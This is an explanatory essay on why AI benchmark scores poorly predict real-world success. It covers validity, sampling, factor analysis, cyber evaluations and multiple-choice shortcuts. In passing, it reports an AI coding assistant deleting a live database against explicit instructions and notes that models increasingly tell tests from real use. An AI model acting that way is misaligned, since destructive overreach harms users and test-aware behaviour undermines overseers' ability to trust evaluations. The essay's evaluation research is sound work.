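# Why AI capabilities are hard to measure, and how far test scores can tell us an AI's chances of success

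## What a benchmark score says and what people want to know

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026), which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is an item, and the share of items that a system gets right is its accuracy. Companies publish accuracies when they release a new model. Lawmakers have started to rely on benchmarks too, and the European Union's AI Act incorporates them in several key provisions (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

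*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nobody can test a system on every request it will ever receive, so a benchmark uses a sample to represent them all. Benchmarks are also fairly quick to run. The US standards agency NIST suggests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though it acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

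Many people who read benchmark scores want to know the chance of a particular event. A shop owner wants to know whether the system will handle a refund properly. A security official wants to know how likely it is that someone with the system's help gets into a hospital's network, and a military planner wants to know which side would win. Accuracy is the share of test items the system got right, and estimating those chances from it requires evidence that the test does not contain.

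### A multiple-choice item and an agent task

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark widely known as MMLU. Students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects, from free sources such as practice exams. One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100.

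To score an item, the researchers end the prompt with "Answer:" and take as the model's choice whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability of coming next. The item scores 1 if that letter is B and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these scores. Random guessing gets 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got 43.9%.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps with tools to complete a task. The line between agents and other systems is not sharp, and *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as more of an agent the more complex its environment is and the less supervision it needs.

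*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with a second language model playing the customer. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The model playing her has instructions, which the agent never sees, to choose whichever option saves more money and to ask for both amounts. The agent has to find the order, read the policy, work out the two amounts, explain the choice and carry out the return.

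At the end, a program checks that the shop's database matches the one correct final state, in which the bottle is being returned and nothing else has changed. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The task scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, however the conversation went. Yao and colleagues concede that a 1 does not guarantee good service. An agent that sent the bottle back without first asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy but could still score 1.

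Other agent benchmarks have similar parts. Terminal-Bench tests agents at a computer's command line, and each of its tasks has a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The agent taking such a test is always a model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can run in many scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses a Terminal-Bench leaderboard that listed 101 agents from 23 scaffolds, with five attempts per agent at each of 89 tasks.

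### Performance, capability and outcome

People often confuse performance, capability and outcomes when they discuss how good an AI system is. Performance is what the system did on a test. Capability is what it can do under stated conditions, and people infer it from performance because they cannot observe it directly. The outcome is what happens when somebody uses the system outside a test.

An agent's test score, its capability and its results in use can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a shop uses an agent like the one in the water-bottle task, and the agent gets 80 of 100 test requests right. If the shop's engineers replace the 20 requests it failed with simple cancellations, which it handles easily, the score rises to 100, but the agent is no more capable and customers notice no difference. If an update instead gives the agent a good command of Portuguese, its capability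 grows, but the score and the service stay the same because the test and the shop's customers use only English. If the shop lets go of the clerk who used to approve each refund, the agent and its score don't change, but mistakes that the clerk used to catch now cost the shop money.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs because she misreads the question. A language model may likewise fail because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer the highest probability of the options. Hendrycks and colleagues got two scores from GPT-3 without changing the model, about 37.7% when the prompt held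 only the question and 43.9% when up to five solved examples came first. It makes little sense to ask which score is the model's real ability, so a claim about capability has to specify the conditions under which it holds.

A benchmark score can also overstate a model's ability. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a high score is a sign of wider ability only if the model did not train on the benchmark's items and has learned the concepts they are about. The first condition has become hard to check now that developers train models on so much text.

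A benchmark score is an uncertain guide even to how a model would do on other questions of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain, because a different draw of questions could have produced a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

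Outcomes are even further removed from test scores. Carro and colleagues exclude them from capability evaluation because measuring them requires a different kind of study, typically one in which researchers give human subjects help from an AI system and measure its effect. In many cases, test results and outcomes have differed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions, and that New York City's official chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. Internal assessments had found both systems capable. These incidents show that a system can test well and still fail in use, but not how often this happens.

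Epoch AI, a research group, gathered more systematic evidence by trying six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. That is one employer with one standard, and a model that falls short of it may still save the staff a good deal of time. But the finding fits an explanation in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) for why AI's economic effects have grown slowly compared with its scores. Benchmark builders often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier models rather than to match human work, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train for the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer problem: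 models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### What a chance of success has to name

A chance of success is the probability that a named system completes a named task under stated conditions. Carro and colleagues list much of what an evaluator should record: the system's name and version, how it was accessed, its settings, its tools, and its inference budget, which is the amount of computing it may use while it works. If anyone is trying to stop the system, the stated conditions must also name that opponent.

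Each of these can change the score a lot. The system is the model together with its scaffold, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) bases its ability profiles on existing benchmarks and acknowledges that these profiles describe models in isolation. Scores also vary by task. GPT-3's 43.9% was an average over subjects that ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

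The number of attempts and the amount of time a system gets matter at least as much. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and to over 30% with a million. OpenAI gives the time per task when it compares two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The scores alone would show the gain of seven points but not that the newer model also needed only about half the time.

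Conditions cover everything else about the setting. Evaluators often use different prompts, scaffolds and amounts of computing power from those in real products, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in the scores it uses. Small differences can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent still succeeds when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or when a database returns its fields in another order. Their study excludes deliberate attacks, and most benchmarks have no opponent. For example, Mei Davis's instructions describe her as sad and in debt, but she is not trying to defraud the shop.

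Someone who hears "80% correct" learns almost none of this, not even whether the system would succeed a second time at a task it has just completed. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with two agents that both average 80% on ten hypothetical tasks. Agent A completes the same eight tasks on every attempt and never completes the other two, while agent B has an independent 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt.

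Yao and colleagues use two measures that pull such agents apart. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt at a given task, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging over the tasks gives the following for eight attempts:

| | One attempt | All eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
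| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 17% | over 99.9% |

The middle column matters to a shop that handles the same kind of refund all day, and the last column matters to a burglar who can try a lock eight times unnoticed. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was about 25%. That second figure would have been 61% if GPT-4o had always failed the same tasks and completed the rest, and about 2% if every attempt had had an independent 61% chance of success.

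A usable statement therefore has to specify the conditions as well as a percentage. An example would be "This version of the model, in this scaffold, with one attempt and two dollars' worth of computing, has an 80% chance of correctly completing a return for an honest, English-speaking customer of this shop."

### From scores to the odds in a conflict

The question about conflict comes from *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2024), in which the philosopher Simon Goldstein discusses disagreement over the odds as a cause of war. He says there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of multiple-choice questions an AI system gets right into a percentage chance of victory.

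Goldstein cites two papers on flaws in benchmarks. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) criticise researchers for publishing averages that hide where a system fails and for rarely releasing item-by-item results. Kapoor and colleagues criticise agent benchmarks for ignoring cost and for having too few held-out items (ones developers have not seen), which lets an agent score well through shortcuts without having the ability being tested. Neither paper is about war, and fixing every flaw they describe would make scores more informative but would not add an opponent to the tests.

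Estimating an AI's chances of success from a test takes several steps. Evaluators define the ability they want to measure, write test items that require it, run the system under recorded conditions, and report the results in enough detail to show where it fails. They then use the results to predict its success on new tasks, and check the prediction against real work. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they also need to consider what they know about the target and its defences. In a conflict, they also have to allow for an opponent who adapts and who may interpret the same evidence differently.

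## Saying what is to be measured

Nobody can observe a capability directly, so people who build a benchmark choose tasks and a scoring rule to stand in for it. For example, GSM8K, a popular benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are short grade-school math word problems, and a model gets a point if its final answer exactly matches the right one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures.

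Psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s for personality and other traits that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to AI in a review of 445 benchmarks, using GSM8K as their worked example. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths problems, but want more clarity when people take a high score as a sign of logical reasoning. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so evaluators have to decide which claim they are making before they can judge the test.

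### Kinds of validity

Content validity is how fully a test's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. GSM8K needs only basic arithmetic, so it would have low content validity as a test of all of mathematics. A test can also require skills that its builders did not intend to measure. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to read carefully and calculate correctly, and it may make a mistake in either even if its reasoning is sound. GSM8K's builders gave their own model a calculator to reduce calculation errors. Bean and colleagues would prefer the benchmark to accept an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and calculate the result itself, so that every model gets the same help.

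Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting people care about. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks, has low ecological validity. One of its tasks is to name the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a highly realistic test, in which its staff used AI models to look for security mistakes in a staging version of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real ones, but nobody knew beforehand how many mistakes there were, so AISI could not calculate the models' accuracy. Realistic tests remain rare. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account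 of how people interact with the system.

Convergent and discriminant validity concern how a test's scores relate to scores on other tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, a model that does well on one should do well on the other, which is convergent validity. Their scores should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, which is discriminant validity. Without that difference, the scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

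*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly to one another, but they agreed about as closely with knowledge benchmarks, so these scores do not separate reasoning from knowledge. Safety benchmarks had a different problem. Those for bias, for instance, often disagreed with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several things.

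BBQ, a bias benchmark, appears to measure reasoning instead. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason poorly. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gives an order closer to that of reasoning benchmarks than to that of other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model, so an improvement in reasoning could look like a reduction in bias.

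Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-text answers gave more similar results than benchmarks on the same subject did, so the scoring method can matter more than the subject. But some benchmarks' results fit their labels well. Benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from benchmarks that test whether they avoid refusing harmless ones, as expected if cautious models refuse more of both.

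Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts later results outside the test. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether the score predicts performance in real deployment. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested something close to this for common sense. They gave 23 models four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request. They then tested whether the commonsense scores improved predictions of results on the other tasks for models from an unfamiliar family, after accounting for size and general ability.

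The clearest gains came on only two of the eight tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about the physical consequences of events in a story. Performance on the sarcasm task remained hard to predict. Revised versions of the benchmarks, two with some questions removed and two with questions reworded, did not predict substantially better than the originals. The eight tasks are themselves small tests, with 31 to about 200 items each, so the study gives only indirect evidence about how well models do in actual use. But it shows that fixing a benchmark's questions does not necessarily make its scores more useful.

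### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders deal with any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model reduced them to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. In a check on 50 papers, the language model rejected one of the nine that a person would have kept.

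For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. To check how much the answers depended on the reviewer, two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, chosen at random. The table shows some of the main results and the agreement between those two reviewers.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between reviewers |
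|---|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% | 54% |
| Uses a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% | 49% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 32% |
| Chooses at least some items at random | 17.1% | 38% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | no figure |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% | 54% |

A definition is contested when experts use the same word for different things, as they do with "harmlessness". Two harmlessness benchmarks can then rank the same models differently without either being wrong. The low use of statistics is a more basic problem. If one model scores two points higher than another and the paper gives no estimate of uncertainty, readers cannot tell whether the gap would appear again in a second run. The 53.4% is a generous count, since it includes papers whose authors only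 argued that their design captured what users want.

Across all 30 questions with fixed answers, the reviewers agreed 68% of the time. Their average kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was a moderate 0.524. Agreement was much weaker on several questions behind the best-known findings. For example, reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defines the ability it measures, a yes-or-no question on which two coin tosses would agree half the time. Some of the disagreement may come from vague papers rather than careless reviewers, but the percentages are rough either way. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024.

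### Choosing items from a task space

Builders choose a benchmark's items from the task space, the much larger set of tasks that could have been used to test the same ability. They can take whatever is easy to get, which researchers call convenience sampling. In the review, 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on this alone. Builders can also keep every item that meets a rule, deliberately choose items from different parts of the space, or define the space and draw from it at random.

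Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, to show what can go wrong with convenience sampling. AI researchers often reuse its questions because they are hard and have clear answers. But the exam's writers chose numbers that students could handle by hand. A problem that ends with 36 × 25 needs the same mathematical insight as an otherwise identical one that ends with 3,647 × 2,589, but the exam contains only problems like the first. A model's score on the exam would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models struggled with at the time of the review.

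Adding another thousand exam questions would only show more precisely how the model does on problems with convenient numbers, and the larger numbers would still be missing. It would be better to divide the possible problems by topic and size of number and draw some from every part, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Bean and colleagues point out that a small set of well-chosen items can be more valid than a large one, and it costs less to run.

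Random sampling also justifies using the usual statistical methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that inferring performance on unseen data from a benchmark score requires supporting assumptions. If the test items weren't drawn at random from the space being tested, researchers have to argue that the items resemble the rest of it. That may be easy for school arithmetic, but for something like running a business, nobody has a list of all the tasks to draw from.

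### Looking for abilities in the scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, attempted to put numbers on construct validity in an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. It starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use to study human abilities:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one AI model's scores on a set of tests, and *f* is a shorter list of the model's levels of a few hidden abilities, called factors. *L* is a grid of weights for how strongly each test depends on each factor, and *e* is the error particular to each test, such as a confusing answer format. Researchers observe only *x*, for many AI models, and estimate the rest from how scores on different tests rise and fall together.

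The equation holds only if a few shared abilities underlie all the scores, scores rise in a straight line with ability, and the weights in *L* are the same for every AI model. If the tests are valid, two mathematics tests should both have high weights on the same factor (convergent validity), and a geography test should have a lower weight on it (discriminant validity).

Kearns fitted the equation to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and called it a general ability, but Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, and the factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary rise together because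 both increase with age, even though they are separate traits.

The thesis therefore changes the equation to let a model's size influence its abilities, and replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score a model would get by guessing. The new version's three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps.

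Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But Kearns also fits a version that includes the curve but not size, and its three main factors are almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than size, seems to have split the dominant factor. Including size did improve two measures of fit that account for model complexity, though it made the overall fit slightly worse.

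Kearns also tested whether the new factors help to predict scores on a task that the model had not seen, by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicting the top fifth of its scores. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). Kearns acknowledges that the data are all multiple-choice scores on rather contrived tasks. The method can show that a set of tests does not separate two abilities, but it is weaker at showing that a factor is the intended ability, because people name the factors afterwards by looking at the tasks.

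Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied similar methods to leading models, whose sizes are mostly secret. The data came from a July 2026 leaderboard and covered 96 models and settings on twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid work. One factor again dominated, accounting for 74.5% of the shared variation, and this time it rose with release date. A ranking of models released months apart may therefore mostly show which ones are newer. Newer models really are better in many ways, but the factor's link to release date makes it hard to say which particular ability has improved.

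The four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which suggests that they measure nothing distinct. Yet several factors together predicted scores on them slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%, though this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Zhu recommends that anyone who calls a benchmark valid say which kind of test it passed.

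### Working from a vague claim to a list of abilities

Suppose a hospital's security official hears that a new AI agent is "good at cyber operations". No benchmark could confirm or refute this claim, because it doesn't describe a specific event. The official could instead write down one that might happen: "This agent, with this scaffold and computing budget, starts from the public internet without a password and takes control of our network within two weeks, while our security staff and software try to stop it."

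The event covers only cases in which somebody is already attacking. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk also depends on which attackers adopt the technology and how much damage they could do. The official would need separate evidence on both.

The next step is to list what the attack requires. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) recommends building benchmarks from published models of how attacks unfold, such as those of the research organisation MITRE, and concludes that current benchmarks still do not cover the whole course of attack and defence. A short version of the list is enough to check two kinds of test that AISI runs: self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, and two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work its way through.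 According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, one range represents a company's network and has 32 steps, and the other represents an industrial control system and has seven.

| What the attack requires | Self-contained tasks | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the hospital and getting into its network | Some relevant skills, such as exploiting websites | Left out, because the agent starts inside |
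| Finding and exploiting weaknesses in its systems | Included | Included |
| Carrying out a plan over many linked steps | Mostly left out | Included |
| Avoiding detection and keeping access while defenders respond | Not among the skills AISI lists | Left out, because there are no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the first kind of test to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. It limits this estimate to tasks that resemble those in the set. The estimate therefore does not cover breaking into a defended hospital's network, which does not resemble those tasks very closely.

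The tests are almost too easy for newer models. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and a later version completed the company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. These results should worry the official, because they are strong evidence about two of the four rows in the table. But even a perfect score on all of these tests would not be evidence about the last row.

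Question-and-answer tests of security knowledge would not fill the gap either. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that such tests alone may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills. Choosing test items by studying real attacks is more promising. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) identifies typical attacks, and the steps that hold attackers back, from more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. It finds that evaluators have concentrated on AI's ability to exploit vulnerabilities and have often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access, where AI models show significant potential.

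Some tests do include defences. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes an index from the consulting firm Booz Allen that measured how far 18 models could get through a defended network. Only Claude Mythos reached the end. The index covers part of the missing row, but the official's event concerns an agent with a scaffold, and Booz Allen gave the models no such supporting software because it wanted to see what each could do alone.

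## Choosing the question format: why multiple choice can create an illusion of understanding

Many test builders use multiple choice because a computer can grade it at almost no cost, and nobody can dispute which option the model picked. Free text is harder to grade because there are thousands of correct ways to explain, for example, why the sky is blue, and no program can list them all. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to Frederick J. Kelly, who introduced it in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays. Kelly later warned that tests built on it reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

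Multiple choice makes grading easy by changing the task. A model answering in free text has to produce a correct answer, whereas in multiple choice it only has to pick the correct answer from a list that also contains wrong ones, called distractors. Someone who cannot name the capital of Kazakhstan may still recognise Astana in a list of four cities. People also rarely ask chatbots to choose from a list of answers. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the requests resembled multiple choice.

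A high score can create the illusion that a model understands the subject, when it has partly been picking options that look like right answers. It can also make us think we understand the model better than we do. A student who gets 90% on a chemistry exam can usually balance an equation that was not on it, so people assume that a model with the same score can too. That assumption could fail even if the model used no such shortcuts, because its knowledge may have gaps where a student's would not.

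### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the answer options reveal about the right answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark came with separate training items, they trained the model on those. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options alone |
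|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Attempts to repair benchmarks have not reliably removed these cues. The first version of TruthfulQA had four options per question, and other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. Version 2, released in response, has one right and one wrong option, but the small model still reached 83%. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the extra distractors. That cut the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the success rate from options alone rose slightly. Distractors written by a language model seem easier to spot. When Chandak and colleagues tried a copy of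 MMLU in which a language model had written everything, the small model got 61%.

These figures show that the cues exist, but they don't show that other models use them. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model that could exploit these cues does not necessarily do so when it can also read the question. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, which is more than twice the rate of random guessing but well short of 41%.

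### Shallow cues and sensible guesses

Larger models can do well when they see only the answer options, even without special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers also read the reasoning that some of the models wrote. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly picked the engine because it was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

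In other cases the models inferred the question and answered it. When a model guessed the question for an ARC item, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if it then answered correctly, but only 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, though the reasoning in this study passed three checks for consistency.

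*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for auditing benchmarks. Three leading models answer each item from its options alone and guess the missing question, and another model compares the guess with the original. The tool flags the item as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. But if it infers that the question is about recycling because the other three do not break down, it has more or less answered the real question.

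On TruthfulQA, the three models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6% as having shortcuts. The 6% is approximate, because the judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of items in a validation set. Removing the flagged items from all 12 benchmarks in the audit left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

The audit weakens the charge that these benchmarks mostly reward superficial tricks, but it does not address the complaint that the model is recognising an answer rather than producing one. A model that infers a question about recycling is still given "soda can" as one of the choices. Its inference is fair evidence of reasoning, but does little to show that it could have answered without the choices.

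Badly written items affected rankings more than shortcuts did. When the researchers removed items with two or more writing faults, some models moved up to two places in the rankings. MMLU-Pro has a question about how an element's atomic number changes, whose right answer is "zero". One of the added distractors is "does not change", so a model can lose the point for a correct answer. The tool flagged 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items for having distractors that are correct.

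### Correcting a score for guessing

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model knows some of the answers and picks at random on the rest. If *k* is the share it knows and each item has four options, a model that scores 70% satisfies:

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.70

This gives *k* = 60%. Out of 100 questions, the model knows 60 and gets another 10 right by guessing on the remaining 40.

Suppose instead that the options give enough away for the model to get 39% of the unknown items right, as the small model did on MMLU:

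*k* + 0.39(1 − *k*) = 0.70

Now *k* is about 51%. Both calculations assume that the model either knows an answer or knows nothing about it, and that it never gets a known item wrong. The second also applies a specially trained model's success rate on all kinds of items to the items that a different model does not know. No one has measured how often that different model gets those items right, so 51% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

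Partial knowledge can change the result a lot. If a model that scores 70% can always rule out two of the four options, it gets half of the unknown items right, and *k* falls to 40%. But distractors can also attract a model that makes a common mistake. If it gets only 10% of the unknown items right and still scores 70%, *k* rises to 67%. The correction also cannot change the ranking of models that took the same test, because it adjusts every score by the same formula.

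Raman and colleagues use the equation in the other direction. They measure how often a model answers correctly in free text, add the share of questions it should get right by guessing, and compare the total with its multiple-choice score. If the multiple-choice score is higher, they call the difference "exploitation". For example, a model that gets 60% in free text should get 70% with four options, so a score of 80% would mean ten points of exploitation.

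### Taking the options away

Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the same questions with and without options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with 670 problems in atmospheric science. The model picked from four options in one version and had to write a program to calculate the answer in the other. In the table, a calculated result counts as correct if it is within 20% of the right value.

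| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Calculated without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, without reasoning | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

Random guessing explains only a small part of the gap. Mistakes in the original benchmark's answer key explain some of it too, but after Ran and colleagues removed the suspect problems, each of the six models they compared still had a gap of 12 to 27 points. The question format also changes the ranking, since DeepSeek's model beats GPT-5.5 by eight points with options and loses to it by seven without them.

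Judging by their responses, one reason is that the models often calculated a value that was far off, noticed that it was not among the options and picked the nearest one. A forecaster who needs the number has no list of options to correct the mistake. Writing a program is an extra demand, but it cannot explain much of the gap for the stronger models. On a related set of problems, their scores with programs were within about three points of their scores with prose.

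Chandak and colleagues propose a more general way to grade free text, called answer matching. The model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. They tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for which a rule-based program can reliably grade free-text answers. The next table uses Scott's π to show how closely each method agreed with that program about which problems Qwen2.5-7B had solved. Scott's π has the same scale as kappa (0 for chance, 1 for complete agreement).

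| Method | Agreement with ground truth |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The model judges each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| A large model grades free text without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a small model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by a large model (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.98 |

The 0.26 shows that a model's success on a multiple-choice problem is a poor guide to whether it can solve the same problem without options. It does not reflect a computer misreading the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only in multiple choice. When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often gave different results for the same problem.

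On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, people graded the free-text answers to provide the ground truth. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to free-text answers also changed the rankings of 17 models. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies optimise chat models for free-text conversation, which is what this format tests.

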